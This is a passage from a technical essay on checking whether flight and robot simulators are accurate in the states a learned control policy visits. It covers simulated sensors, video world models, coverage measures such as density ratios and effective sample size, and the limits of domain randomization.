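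Even a perfect simulator will not match every run if the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the policy wins 70 percent of fights from a given start, depending on gusts. A perfect simulator with its own random gusts will agree with the real outcome in only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent, of runs.

### Model error, sensor noise and chance

To judge a difference between simulation and reality, a team needs to know how much real runs differ from each other. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes a physical experiment where a policy learned to change the drag in a flow. The researchers replayed recorded command sequences five times each and plotted the average and the range. A simulated result within such a range is not evidence of a simulator error, though a wide range could hide one.

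With repeated runs from the same start and with the same commands, a team can estimate the systematic error, meaning the difference between the simulated and real averages:

(systematic error)² = D_sr² − ½ D_rr² − ½ D_ss²

D_sr is the root-mean-square difference between a simulated and a real run, D_rr between two real runs, and D_ss between two simulated runs. If D_sr is 5 knots, D_rr is 4 knots and the simulator has no randomness, so that D_ss is zero, the systematic error is √(5² − 4²/2), or about 4.1 knots. The subtraction removes the effect of random sensor noise and gusts, but not the error from a sensor that always reads too high. The team should also compare the spread of simulated and real runs, because a simulator with the right average speed may still produce too few of the rare stalls that lose fights.

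When comparing two actions inside the simulator, the team should use the same random gusts for both. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two simulated futures do not isolate the effect of a decision if hidden background factors also differ. Nobody can repeat a gust in flight, but *Counterfactual World Models* offers an approximation:

result of the other action ≈ observed result + (simulated result of the other action − simulated result of the action taken)

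Suppose the simulator predicts a loss of 10 knots for the pull the policy made and 18 for a harder one, and the aircraft lost 14. Adding the 4-knot difference to the second prediction gives an estimate of 22 knots for the harder pull in the same air. In four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variance the predictions explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent. It works over short times when the disturbance and the action act as separate forces, and can fail when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as with a worn actuator. A team also can't use it to determine whether the extra 4 knots came from a gust or from a simulator error.

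Feeding measured variables into a model can help locate an error. At 54 degrees, disturbances missing from the model affected the X-31A's roll rate, and the simulated sideslip was also wrong. When Weiss and colleagues fed the measured roll rate into the model, the sideslip matched better, so part of the sideslip error had come from the roll rate. But some "measurements" themselves depend on models. Engineers calculate drag in flight from acceleration, weight and estimated thrust, and above 45 degrees two thrust models led to clearly different drag estimates for the X-31A.

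Finally, as in the audit of the legged-robot simulator, a team should count independent recordings, not steps. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests predictions about simulated companies under different strategies and calculates statistical significance by company, because predictions for the same company are related. In flight testing, each flight should count as at most one independent recording, since all its steps share the same aircraft, sensor calibration and weather.

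## Simulated sensors along the paths a policy chooses

A policy acts on what its sensors report, so an error in a simulated sensor can change its actions even if the simulated motion is perfect. Let h be the sensor model, which turns the state s and the surroundings e (sunlight, cloud, terrain) into an observation:

action in simulation: a = π(h_sim(s, e))

action in reality: a = π(h_real(s, e))

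Replays and short segments take their actions from a recording, so they cannot reveal errors in the sensor model h. Matched runs are affected by these errors but do not separate them from errors in the simulated motion.

The policy's path also determines what the sensor has to measure. In the pursuit, it sets the range to the opponent, which side of the opponent faces the sensor, and whether the background is sky, ground or sun. It can also put the aircraft's own wing in the way. Motion blur depends on how the policy moves the camera. *GaussGym* (2025), a simulator for training robots to move using camera images, imitates this blur by blending several images offset along the camera's direction of travel. Checking a sensor model only against recordings of gentle flying does not test it for a policy that flies hard turns.

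### Signature tables and rendered scenes

The simplest sensor models use a table. A radar table lists how strongly the target reflects radar waves (its radar cross-section) for each viewing direction (the aspect angle). An infrared table lists how much heat the target radiates in each direction. The simulator looks up the value for the current direction, adjusts it for range and computes whether the sensor detects the target.

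The power of a radar echo is proportional to the cross-section divided by the fourth power of the range. If the table overstates the cross-section tenfold, the simulated detection range is about 1.8 times the true range (10^(1/4)). Errors of this size are plausible, because an aircraft's cross-section can change tenfold within a few degrees. Suppose engineers measured the opponent only from directions within 15 degrees of its wing plane. In a turning fight the opponent banks steeply, and a pursuer inside the turn faces its upper surface, for which the table has no measurements. The simulator must then clamp or extrapolate, as it does at the end of an aerodynamic table.

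Close range causes a different problem for radar, because a radar cross-section describes a target so distant that the waves reaching it are practically flat. A common rule puts the minimum distance at 2D²/λ, where D is the target's size and λ is the wavelength. For a 15-meter aircraft and 3-centimeter waves, this is 15 kilometers, but the gun zone in the simulated duel ends at about 900 meters. In infrared, the opponent's engine heat changes as it adjusts its throttle in response to the policy, and a table indexed only by aspect angle omits this effect.

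Camera simulators more often render images, computing the light that reaches each pixel from models of shapes, materials and lighting. They can do this from any viewpoint, but the materials and lighting have to be right at each one. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a set of reading notes on robot simulators, describes SIMPLER, a method that pastes the simulated robot arm and objects onto photographs of the real scene. On one robot's tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.92, compared with 0.78 for averaging over many fully rendered versions of the scene. But a photograph shows the background from a single viewpoint, so the method works only for fixed cameras and not for a camera on an aircraft, where the background changes during flight.

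The measurements below come from cameras on cars and robots, so they apply to radar and infrared sensors only by analogy.

### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Engineers can also reconstruct a scene from recorded images. The most common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft, colored blobs. An algorithm adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded viewpoints match the recordings. The algorithm can compensate for wrong geometry by adjusting color and opacity, but the scene then looks right only near those viewpoints.

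Researchers often score the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² ÷ mean squared pixel error)

M is the largest possible pixel value. Losing 3 dB doubles the squared error, and losing 10 dB multiplies it by ten.

*Para-Lane* (Ni, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much rendered views worsen away from the recorded path, using drives through 25 scenes in each of three parallel lanes. It reconstructs the scenes from some lanes and compares the rendered views with photographs from others. The drives took place at different times, so changes in light account for part of the error. *MV2* (Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by filming 50 scenes simultaneously from a car, a scooter in another lane and a drone.

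| Test | PSNR on the recorded path | PSNR from other viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, standard splatting from one lane | 23.0 dB | 17.1 dB one lane over, 16.3 dB two lanes over |
| Dharavath and colleagues, best method, from a car camera | 27.0 dB | 25.4 dB from another camera on the car, 20.2 dB from the scooter |
| Dharavath and colleagues, standard splatting from the drone | 29.1 dB | 11.4 dB from the scooter, 10.4 dB from the car |

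A shift of one lane, typically 3 to 4 meters, almost quadrupled the squared error in Ni and colleagues' test. With the same number of training images, recording one lane on each side of the test lane instead of two on the same side raised PSNR somewhat, from 17.9 to 18.7 dB. Better methods help mainly near the recorded path. *DriveSplat* (2025) outperformed its competitors at shifts of 1 and 2 meters, but not at 5 meters.

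Standard tests miss most of this loss because they hold out every eighth image of a recording, so each test image has training images on both sides. Jia and Appia (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared this with holding out the same number of images from one continuous sector. Across 16 scenes and three versions of Gaussian splatting, PSNR was 3 to 12 dB lower in the unseen sector. It was still 5.8 dB lower for the 31 images that fell into both test sets, so the drop was not just due to harder images in the sector. Quality declined as the angle to the nearest training view increased (correlation −0.58 across 492 images), and a team can calculate this angle for any simulated path without new recordings.

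*Point as Skeleton* (2026) points out that a new path can also bring into view vehicles that the recording camera never captured. The recording contains no information about how they looked.

### A lost track

An image error matters only if it changes what the policy does. Suppose the pursuit policy relies on an infrared tracker that loses the opponent when the opponent's contrast with the background falls below 1. In a descending turn, the opponent passes in front of warm ground, and its contrast is 1.05 in simulation but 0.95 in reality. The tracker therefore keeps the opponent in simulation and loses it in real flight.

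In simulation the tracker holds the opponent and the policy keeps pulling into the turn, but the real tracker loses the opponent, so the policy eases the turn and flies toward the last known position. If the opponent's bearing changes by 15 degrees per second, after two seconds it is 30 degrees from where the tracker lost it and may be outside the tracker's field of view. The policy then begins to search, which takes the real aircraft into states that the simulated one seldom visits. The same 10 percent error would have made no difference against a cold sky, with a contrast of 5.

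In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of feedback with a driving policy that plans its path from camera images. They kept the scenes, the policy and the other car's motion the same and changed only the other car's appearance. In one version, the car was reconstructed from the recording, with some sides missing or distorted. In the other, it was a complete 3D model generated from a single recorded image. The policy received new images and replanned every half second.

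Each version went through 54 runs of 16 seconds across nine scenes. The policy avoided a collision in 12 runs with the reconstructed car and in 34 with the complete one, a difference of 41 percentage points (95 percent interval 26 to 56). The simulator used the same boxes to detect collisions in both versions, so the difference came from the policy's reactions to the images. Two other methods of generating a complete car gave 33 and 30 collision-free runs on the same backgrounds. The method with 30 had the best score for overall image realism, so a slightly better score did not mean fewer collisions.

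No real car drove these encounters, so we don't know which version was closer to reality. The complete car could make the policy look safer than it is if its outlines were unrealistically clear. But a team with only the reconstructed car would probably have blamed the policy for many of the collisions.

To test the sensor model directly, a team can record real images along the policy's path and render simulated ones from the same positions. It should then compare the tracker's output for each pair, because pixel error gives a blurred cloud as much weight as a missing wing. A closed-loop run shows whether the differences change the maneuver. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes running a driving system on 50 reconstructed clips, first with simulated sensor data and then with real perception results adjusted to the simulated position. Both runs included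 the traffic and vehicle models, so comparing the results helps separate those models' errors from the sensor model's.

### Video models that generate the next image

A learned video model generates the next images from recent ones and the policy's action, and it tends to produce a plausible picture even far from any recording. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares such a model with NuRec, which simulates from reconstructed scenes. The developers ran driving policies in both simulators, then fixed the resulting paths and rendered all of them in each. Near the paths in the original recordings, the two were about equally realistic. Farther away, NuRec's images deteriorated sharply, while the video model's remained much more stable.

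The realism score, Fréchet video distance, compares the statistics of generated videos with those of real ones. A model can score well by inventing a convincing hedge where the real road has a side street. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a driving simulator from the carmaker XPeng, can use a 3D record of a real place, but it fills any gaps in the record with content based on its training. To prepare it for new paths, the developers rendered about a million reference videos along alternative paths. During training, it still had to reproduce the real video from the recorded path, because no other real video of the drive existed.

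Errors also build up over a run. In the better of two versions of OmniDreams, the distance from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five.

OmniDreams and NuRec ranked four driving policies in the same order over 501 scenes, but the scoring counted collisions and off-road events only while the car was within 4 meters of the recorded path. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about policies that leave that corridor, and the developers did not compare the ranking with real drives. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses a similar rule, which freezes a run's score once the car leaves the corridor. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reports that two reconstruction methods ranked five policy configurations alike, but this comparison cannot reveal errors that both methods share. *RealEngine*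 (2025) compares simulated sensor data with real data and finds that planners' scores differ by only about 1 percent, but the test was open-loop on recorded scenes, so the planners' choices did not affect where the camera went.

### Do video models rank policies as real trials do?

Robot researchers have tested this more directly. *ProWorld* (2026), *BWM* (2026) and *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) compare the success rates predicted by video models with those of real robots. *Inertial Video World Models* uses real success rates from separate trials. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) use a physics simulator as the reference, so their results show only that two simulators agree.

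| Video model | Comparison | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | 12 policy–task pairs | Real robots | 0.95 |
| Jeon and Ye | Policies across several tasks and environments | Real robots | 0.99 |
| *BWM* | 1 policy, 6 tasks, 25 runs per task | Real robot | 0.91 |
| *Inertial Video World Models* | 4 policies, 2 drawer tasks | Separate real trials | 0.99 (calculated from the success rates) |
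| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies, 300 starts each | Physics simulator | 0.99 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies, 240 action sequences | Physics simulator | 0.94 (rank correlation) |

A model's predictions can correlate highly with real results and still have large errors. In *Inertial Video World Models*, the four policies succeeded in 0, 63.0, 79.7 and 87.1 percent of real trials, while the model predicted 13.9, 55.6, 58.3 and 69.4 percent. The model ranked the policies correctly, but its predictions were off by as much as 21 points. The correlation is high largely because one policy failed every real trial. A team choosing between two good policies needs more accurate predictions.

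For Ctrl-World, another video model, agreement with a physics simulator was a poor guide to agreement with reality. Its correlation with the simulator was 0.99 across five policies trained on 10 to 100 percent of the data. *BWM* used it to predict one policy's success at six real tasks, and the correlation was only 0.19. *ProWorld* found a correlation of 0.33 for it in tests on real robots. The tests involved different robots and training data, so they do not isolate the cause of the gap.

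Many of the errors overstated how well the policies performed. In *BWM*'s test, the real robot pushed a ball into a box in 32 percent of runs. Three other video models and a version of BWM trained only on successful runs predicted 80 to 100 percent. Adding failed runs to BWM's training data reduced its prediction to 36 percent and raised its correlation across the six tasks from 0.16 to 0.91. Singh's simulators had a similar flaw because their training data contained no falls. In *ProWorld*, failure data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95. A second video model tested in *PrimeSim* had the opposite bias, underestimating the three best policies by 12 to 18 points.

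A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a modeling error, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). *Sim-as-eval* describes an extreme case from a study called AutoEval, which used a rendered simulator in the style of SIMPLER. One policy failed all 50 simulated attempts at a task in a sink but succeeded in 47 of 50 real ones. Nobody had validated the simulator on that family of policies.

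## Measuring how well validation data cover the visited states

Before relying on a simulator for a new policy, a test team can check how much of the simulator's validation data comes from states that the policy visits. Engineers made a version of this check long before learned policies existed. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) distinguish a model's validation domain, where comparisons with experiments have shown that the model is accurate enough for its purpose, from its application domain, where engineers need its predictions.

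By their account, the validation domain covers the whole application domain in most engineering design. It covers only part of the application domain in cases such as a new car structure in a crash or a probe entering another planet's atmosphere. For many high-consequence systems, the two domains do not overlap at all, because nobody can run closely related experiments.

Oberkampf and colleagues call validation results "historical statements" about how accurate a model was on particular problems. Any claim about a new problem is an inference from those results. The inference should be stronger when the new problem is close to the old ones, but for complex processes they consider the space in which closeness would be measured ill-defined.

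US rules for flight training simulators use a similar idea. A rule in the Federal Register (2016) covers each simulator's "validation envelope", how it relates to the training maneuvers, and how to expand it with existing flight-test data. Training maneuvers are known in advance, as is the envelope of a hand-written controller. A learned policy's application domain is the distribution of states it visits, so the team has to check how much of its time the policy spends in states the validation data cover, as well as whether the two regions overlap.

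### Drawing a boundary around the data

NAFEMS's *validation domain* entry defines the domain as the region spanned by all validation points. A common way to compute such a region is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Coverage is then

coverage = volume of the hull ÷ volume of the application domain

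The convex hull counts empty regions as covered. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. A test there would not change the measured coverage, although it might be the most informative test available.

In many dimensions the hull has the opposite fault and leaves out almost all possible states. Suppose these states fill a ball in d dimensions. Each data point defines a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the center of the large ball to that point. Together the small balls contain the whole hull, and each takes up at most 1/2^d of the large ball's volume, so the hull of n points covers at most n ÷ 2^d of the large ball. In the thirty dimensions of the pursuit, a million validation steps cover less than 0.1 percent of the ball. *On the expected number of facets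 for the convex hull of samples* (2024) likewise finds that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension and is generally largest for distributions with hard limits, which a flight envelope has.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured this effect on photographs. They used random projection to reduce each image to a few numbers, then checked what share of test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 81 percent with ten numbers, 48 percent with twenty and 22 percent with thirty. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, so a useful coverage measure should have counted nearly all as covered.

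Even though the laws of flight confine real data to a thin region of the thirty dimensions, a team may still need a very large number of samples. When Balestriero and colleagues sampled points along a bent line, where a single number fixes each position, the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the line passed through. A team also can't rely on a flat plot of the data. When Balestriero and colleagues drew the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, none of eight common methods preserved the fact that every corner lies outside the hull of the others, and the plots tended to make corners look surrounded.

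Being outside the hull also says little about error, because modern image classifiers work well on images that lie outside it.

### The share of time outside the data

A simpler measure starts from the policy's own steps. The team divides the states and actions into cells, counts the validation steps in each cell and computes

share outside = policy steps in cells with fewer than m validation steps ÷ all policy steps

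The inputs are the policy's simulated runs, the validation data, the cells and the minimum count m. In the earlier two-region example, region B (high angles of attack) holds 2 percent of the validation data and 40 percent of the policy's steps. With 1,000 validation steps, 20 fall in B, so the share of policy steps outside the covered cells is zero if m is 1 and 40 percent if m is 50. Cell size matters just as much. One large cell for B would hide any gap within the region, while very small cells in thirty dimensions would leave almost every policy step in a cell with no validation data.

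Kernel density estimation avoids fixed cells. It places a small smooth bump on each validation point and adds them up:

estimated density at x = (1/n) × sum over validation points v of K_h(x − v)

Here K_h is the kernel, a bump of width h. A policy step counts as outside the validation data if the estimated density at its state is below a threshold. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* favors this method over a hull because it can mark several separate regions as covered without including the gaps between them. The method requires choosing h instead of a cell size. If h is too large, real gaps in the data count as covered, and if it is too small, almost every policy step counts as outside.

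*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports that a density measure of this kind correlates with the errors of learned models of the forces between atoms. But learned models tend to be accurate where they had plenty of training data. There is no similar reason to expect a flight simulator built from equations and wind-tunnel tables to be more accurate where there are many validation flights.

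### Distance to the nearest validation point

A count treats a policy step just outside the data like one far away from it. The distance to the nearest validation point distinguishes them:

D(x) = smallest value, over validation points v, of √(sum over variables k of ((x_k − v_k) ÷ ℓ_k)²)

The difference in each variable is divided by a scale ℓ_k so that degrees and knots can be combined in one distance. The scale should be the change in that variable that matters physically, and the choice of scales can change which validation point is nearest. Suppose the policy flies at 40 degrees and 250 knots, and there are validation points at 30 degrees and 250 knots and at 40 degrees and 200 knots. With scales of 2 degrees and 20 knots, their distances are 5 and 2.5, so the second point is nearer. With scales of 10 degrees and 5 knots, the distances are 1 and 10, so the first point is nearer.

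In *Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric*, Atamturktur, Egeberg and colleagues (2015) propose a coverage measure that gives more weight to variables with more influence on the model's output and penalizes extrapolation beyond the experiments. The measure applies to a whole operational domain, but a team could average it over the states a policy visits instead. The weighting is sensible if the model is roughly right. But if a simulated wing never stalls, the simulator will understate the effect of a few degrees of angle of attack near the real stall, and the measure will count validation points on the other side of the stall as close neighbors. Engineers should therefore set the scales for such variables from wind-tunnel or flight data.

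A distance of 5 means little until the team compares it with the distances from each validation flight to the nearest point in any other validation flight. If these are usually below 1.5, a policy step at 5 is far from the data. In Singh's audit, the policies that fell in every episode visited states and actions several times further from the training data than a policy that walked, so distance can be a useful warning.

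Even with well-chosen scales, the measure has two weaknesses. A single validation point makes its whole neighborhood look covered, even if a faulty sensor produced it. And if the data vary in all thirty dimensions, halving the typical distance takes about a billion (2^30) times as many points, so collecting more flights of the same kind barely improves the score.

### Density ratios from a classifier

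None of these measures compares how often a state occurs under the policy with how often it occurs in the validation data, and the error bounds depend on this ratio. Estimating both densities and dividing them works badly when the state has many dimensions, because small errors in a very small denominator produce large errors in the ratio. A classifier can estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

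The team takes equal numbers of policy steps and validation steps, mixes them, and trains a classifier to output c(x), the probability that step x came from the policy. For an ideal classifier, c(x) is the policy's density divided by the sum of the two densities, so

density ratio w(x) = c(x) ÷ (1 − c(x))

If the numbers of policy and validation steps are unequal, the result must be multiplied by the number of validation steps and divided by the number of policy steps. With equal numbers, the ideal output in region B is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.02), or 0.952, which gives a ratio of 20. In region A it is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.98), or 0.380, which gives 0.61. The classifier's accuracy summarizes this difference poorly. Guessing "policy" in B and "validation" in A is right only 69 percent of the time, which could suggest that the two sets are fairly similar.

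Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, use a related method that learns the ratio directly. It searches for the positive function f that maximizes

average of ln f(x) over policy steps − average of f(x) over validation steps

In region B this is 0.40 ln f − 0.02 f, which is highest at f = 20. The method needs only samples from both sets.

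Both methods are least reliable where the policy visits states with little or no validation data. A classifier output of 0.99 means a ratio of 99, and 0.999 means 999, but a small change in training can move the output from one to the other. Where there are no validation data, the true ratio is infinite, but the classifier still gives a finite estimate that depends mostly on how the network extrapolates. The team should therefore check the share of visited states outside the validation data and the nearest-neighbor distance before trusting a moderate ratio.

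A classifier can also separate the two sets for reasons unrelated to coverage. Recorded flights contain sensor noise and gusts, and simulated runs may contain neither. The classifier can then separate the sets by these differences alone, which makes it look as if the validation data cover none of the visited states. To test for this, the team can simulate short segments of the validation flights and train a second classifier to distinguish them from the recordings. If it succeeds, the first classifier may be detecting the same artifacts, or errors in the simulator. The team should score both classifiers on whole flights held out of training, because neighboring steps of the same flight are nearly identical and a classifier can memorize them.

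### What a thousand samples are worth

Given density ratios, a team can estimate the simulator's average error under the policy from validation data by weighting each validation step by its ratio. The estimate will be imprecise if a few steps carry most of the weight. Effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted samples:

n_eff = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

In the example, 980 of the 1,000 validation steps have a weight of 0.61 and 20 have a weight of 20. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,370, so the effective sample size is about 120. If 10 percent of the validation steps lay in B instead of 2 percent, the effective sample size would be 500.

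Even 120 is too high here, because the formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the weights, and this simulator errs mostly in B, where there are few data. The weighted estimate of the policy's error rate is 2.1 percent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. About 50 steps drawn from the policy's own distribution would give an equally precise estimate.

The formula also treats steps as independent. Suppose the 1,000 steps come from 50 flights of 20 steps each, and all 20 steps in B come from one flight. Summing the weights within each flight and applying the formula to the totals gives an effective sample of six flights, but only one of them provides evidence about B.

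Effective sample size fails badly when the policy visits states that are entirely missing from the data. If every validation step lies in A but the policy spends 40 percent of its time in B, each step has a weight of 0.6 and the formula returns 1,000, a perfect score. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be 1 but is 0.6. The shortfall of 0.4 is the share of the policy's time spent outside the data. Software that rescales weights to average 1 hides this shortfall, so a team should report the average before rescaling.

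### Choices that decide the answer

All of these measures depend on which variables the team includes in x. Leaving out a variable can never lower the true effective sample size and usually raises it, because steps that differed only in that variable now look alike. A team that drops enough variables can make any data set look adequate. It should settle the list of variables before computing coverage and give a physical reason for each omission.

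Different parts of the simulator depend on different variables, so coverage can be measured separately for each part, using only the variables it needs. The aerodynamic model needs the angle of attack, sideslip, speed, rotation rates and control positions, while the sensor model needs the range, viewing direction and background. This replaces one thirty-dimensional problem with several that have fewer dimensions, but it works only where the parts do not interact. When the aircraft is directly behind its opponent, for example, the opponent's wake makes the aerodynamic forces depend on relative position too, so the coverage measure for the aerodynamic model must include it.

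Actions belong in x as well. Otherwise, states where the learned policy keeps pulling at 25 degrees would count as covered, even though the pilots always eased off there. Recent history also matters whenever the recorded state is incomplete. A wing that pitches up quickly can briefly keep its lift beyond the angle at which it would stall if it pitched up slowly. Unless x includes the pitch rate or the angle a moment earlier, flights that reached 30 degrees slowly would wrongly count as covering a policy that reaches 30 degrees in half a second.

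Averages over time give little weight to rare states, however dangerous. Suppose a policy is outside the data for 0.1 percent of its steps. In a full-length run of 15,000 steps, that is 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds, and those could be the 0.3 seconds in which it nearly hits the opponent in every single run. Reporting the share of runs that ever leave the data, next to the share of steps, would expose this. A team can also multiply each step's frequency by a weight h for its possible consequences and measure coverage under the result:

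weighted distribution ∝ d_π(s, a) × h(s, a)

The simulator is a poor source for h, because if it did not model stalls, stalling would appear safe. A list of hazards such as loss of control, ground impact and collision is cruder but does not depend on the simulator being right.

The choice of opponents has a similar effect. Suppose the policy spends 20 percent of its time in region B against one opponent and 60 percent against another, and the team pools equal numbers of steps from both. The pooled share is 40 percent and the effective sample size is again 120, but the separate effective sample sizes are about 380 for the first opponent and 55 for the second. The team should report the separate figures because the pooled one is not accurate for either opponent.

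The coverage estimate can also depend on the method used. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, found that a related score for ranking randomized policies was very sensitive to the method used. If a team's conclusion changes when it switches from distances to a classifier, it should investigate the states where the two methods give different results before choosing a number to report.

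### Using the simulator to decide where to test the simulator

A team finds the states a policy visits by running the policy in the simulator being validated. If that simulator is wrong, the real aircraft may visit other states, and the team will have measured coverage of the wrong ones. In the pursuit, the validation data could cover the simulated states well and still miss the low, slow states where the real aircraft ends up.

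This circularity does limited damage, because the real aircraft can leave the simulated distribution only after a simulator error in a state that the policy visits in simulation. If validation data cover those states and show practically no errors in them, the real aircraft can only rarely end up elsewhere. If the data show errors there, the team has found a fault in the simulator, even though it does not yet know where the real policy will go. This reasoning fails when the data do not cover the simulated states, when small errors within the team's tolerance add up over many steps, or when x omits a variable that matters.

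After a few early real runs, the team can check directly by training a classifier to distinguish the policy's real steps from its simulated ones and examining the states in which the classifier succeeds. But a small number of runs cannot rule out rare departures. If none of ten independent runs enters the low, slow region, the true share of runs that do could still be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence). When a safety pilot takes over early, the record also lacks the states the policy would have reached next, so the team should count interventions as possible departures from the data.

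Existing recordings can also help to correct the simulated distribution. Katdare and colleagues split the ratio a team really wants into two factors:

d_real ÷ ν = (d_sim ÷ ν) × (d_real ÷ d_sim)

Here ν is the distribution of the real data, and d_sim and d_real are the distributions of states the policy visits in the simulator and in reality. The team can learn the first factor from samples, as above. To estimate the second, the method uses the fact that the policy can be in a state only if it started there or moved there from another state. Real recordings show which states follow which, so the method weights those recorded transitions by the first factor and adjusts the second until the visits to each state match the starts and arrivals there. The second factor should be close to 1 if the simulator is good, which makes it easier to estimate.

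Katdare and colleagues tested this method on a robot arm moved by a conventional controller. The squared error of the predicted performance was about 60 percent lower than that of the simulator alone. Three methods that used the recordings without the simulator had about three times the simulator's squared error. However, the method needs recordings with sufficient coverage, which people provided in this test by steering the arm through its workspace. If the recordings contain no low, slow flight, the method has no transitions from those conditions to weight. In tests between pairs of simulators, its accuracy also declined significantly once the difference between them exceeded about 60 percent.

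Where flights are scarce, a team can run the policy in several versions of the simulator, varying parameters such as drag within their uncertainty. In some versions, the aircraft will lose more speed in hard turns, so the policy will reach low, slow states in simulation before anyone flies. The team can then measure coverage for each version and use the worst result. As in training, varying the parameters does not help with an effect that is missing from every version.

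The team also needs data covering policies that training has not yet produced. Dann and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and address it by alternating between collecting data and searching for policies that expose the simulator's errors. A coverage figure applies to only one trained policy, so the team has to recompute it after every retraining.

### Covered states with large errors

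High coverage means that a team has evidence about the states a policy visits, though that evidence may be unfavorable. If 40 percent of the validation steps in the example lay in region B, the density ratios would all be 1 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. The simulator would still be wrong in 5 percent of steps in B, but the team would know the error rate more precisely.

*Defining Predictive Maturity for Validated Numerical Simulations* proposes an index that accounts for both coverage and goodness of fit. In an application to a model of how beryllium deforms, coverage proved as important as fit. A single index is convenient for tracking progress, but good coverage can offset poor accuracy in the score. For a policy that spends 40 percent of its time in one region, a team is better off reporting coverage and accuracy separately for each region. It should also leave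 out any data used to tune the simulator, since the tuning itself produces some of the agreement with those data.

Poor coverage does not prove that the simulator is wrong. Oberkampf and colleagues accept that predictions beyond the validation domain can be well founded where scientists understand the physics, provided the model matched the experiments "for the right reasons". Tuning parameters until a model fits gives little support for such predictions. A model of the airflow over a stalled wing needs many more flight tests at each new speed than a model of an aircraft's free fall under gravity.

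Good coverage at nearby points can mislead for the same reason. According to NAFEMS, analysts assume that a model's error at a new point is similar to its error at neighboring validation points. They also recognize that accuracy changes where the model's assumptions stop holding, such as when smooth flow becomes turbulent. A hundred flights at a 24-degree angle of attack, where the air still follows the wing, may be poor evidence of the model's accuracy at 26 degrees, where the air has begun to separate from the wing.

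## Whether domain randomization can replace validation in visited states

Collecting validation data in the states a policy visits requires flights, some of them dangerous. Engineers hope to need fewer flights by using domain randomization, which means training one policy on many versions of a simulator instead of finding out which version is right. If the policy wins whether drag is 30 percent higher or 30 percent lower than expected, the team may not need to know the drag exactly.

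The engineers first choose which parameters to vary, such as mass, drag and control delay, and a range for each. At the start of every run, a program draws a value for each parameter and builds a simulator from them. The policy flies the run without receiving the values. Training then searches for the policy with the best average:

π_DR = the policy π with the highest average of J_ξ(π), with ξ drawn from p

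Here ξ is the list of parameter values, p is the distribution they come from, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's average total reward in the simulator with those values.

*GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum. For the first, the researchers redrew the mass, inertia and motor response times every ten runs, each between 90 and 110 percent of its nominal value. For the second, they kept the values fixed. Over 1,000 test runs with randomized parameters, the first policy earned an average reward of 643 and the second 440. All the test runs were simulated, so they show that the first policy became less sensitive to these parameters, but not that it would fly a real quadrotor.

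Control theorists had a similar idea before roboticists did. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, credit Mathukumalli Vidyasagar with proposing in 2001 to design controllers for their average performance over random models. In 2016 Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a camera-guided quadrotor entirely on rendered scenes with heavily randomized appearance, and in 2018 OpenAI randomized friction and appearance to train a robot hand. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls randomization the "dominant mitigation" for the gap between simulation and reality, but two other papers from 2026 describe its limits. According to *Physical AI* (2026), varying the images cannot correct errors in the dynamics or in how the robot executes commands. According to *World Models* (2026), randomizing the dynamics is often insufficient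 too, because it varies parameters inside a physics engine whose structure may be wrong.

### The argument for replacement

Leibovich and colleagues spell out the hypothesis behind the method, and it yields an argument for doing without validation:

1. The real system behaves like one of the simulators in the randomized family.
2. The policy performs well in every simulator in the family.
3. Therefore, the policy performs well in reality.

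The argument is valid. If ξ* stands for the parameter values that match reality, then

J_real(π) = J_ξ*(π) ≥ the lowest J_ξ(π) in the family

and a team can estimate the right-hand side without flying. The first premise needs to hold only in the states the policy visits, but checking it there is itself validation.

### What follows if reality is in the family

Most of the theory assumes the first premise and works out what follows. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) bound how much less reward the randomized policy earns in the real system than the best possible policy for that system. Suppose the family contains M simulators, and some policy comes within C of the best possible reward in each of them. The randomized policy has the highest average reward across the family, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls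 add up to at most M × C. None of them is negative, so its shortfall in any one simulator, including the one that matches the real system, is at most M × C.

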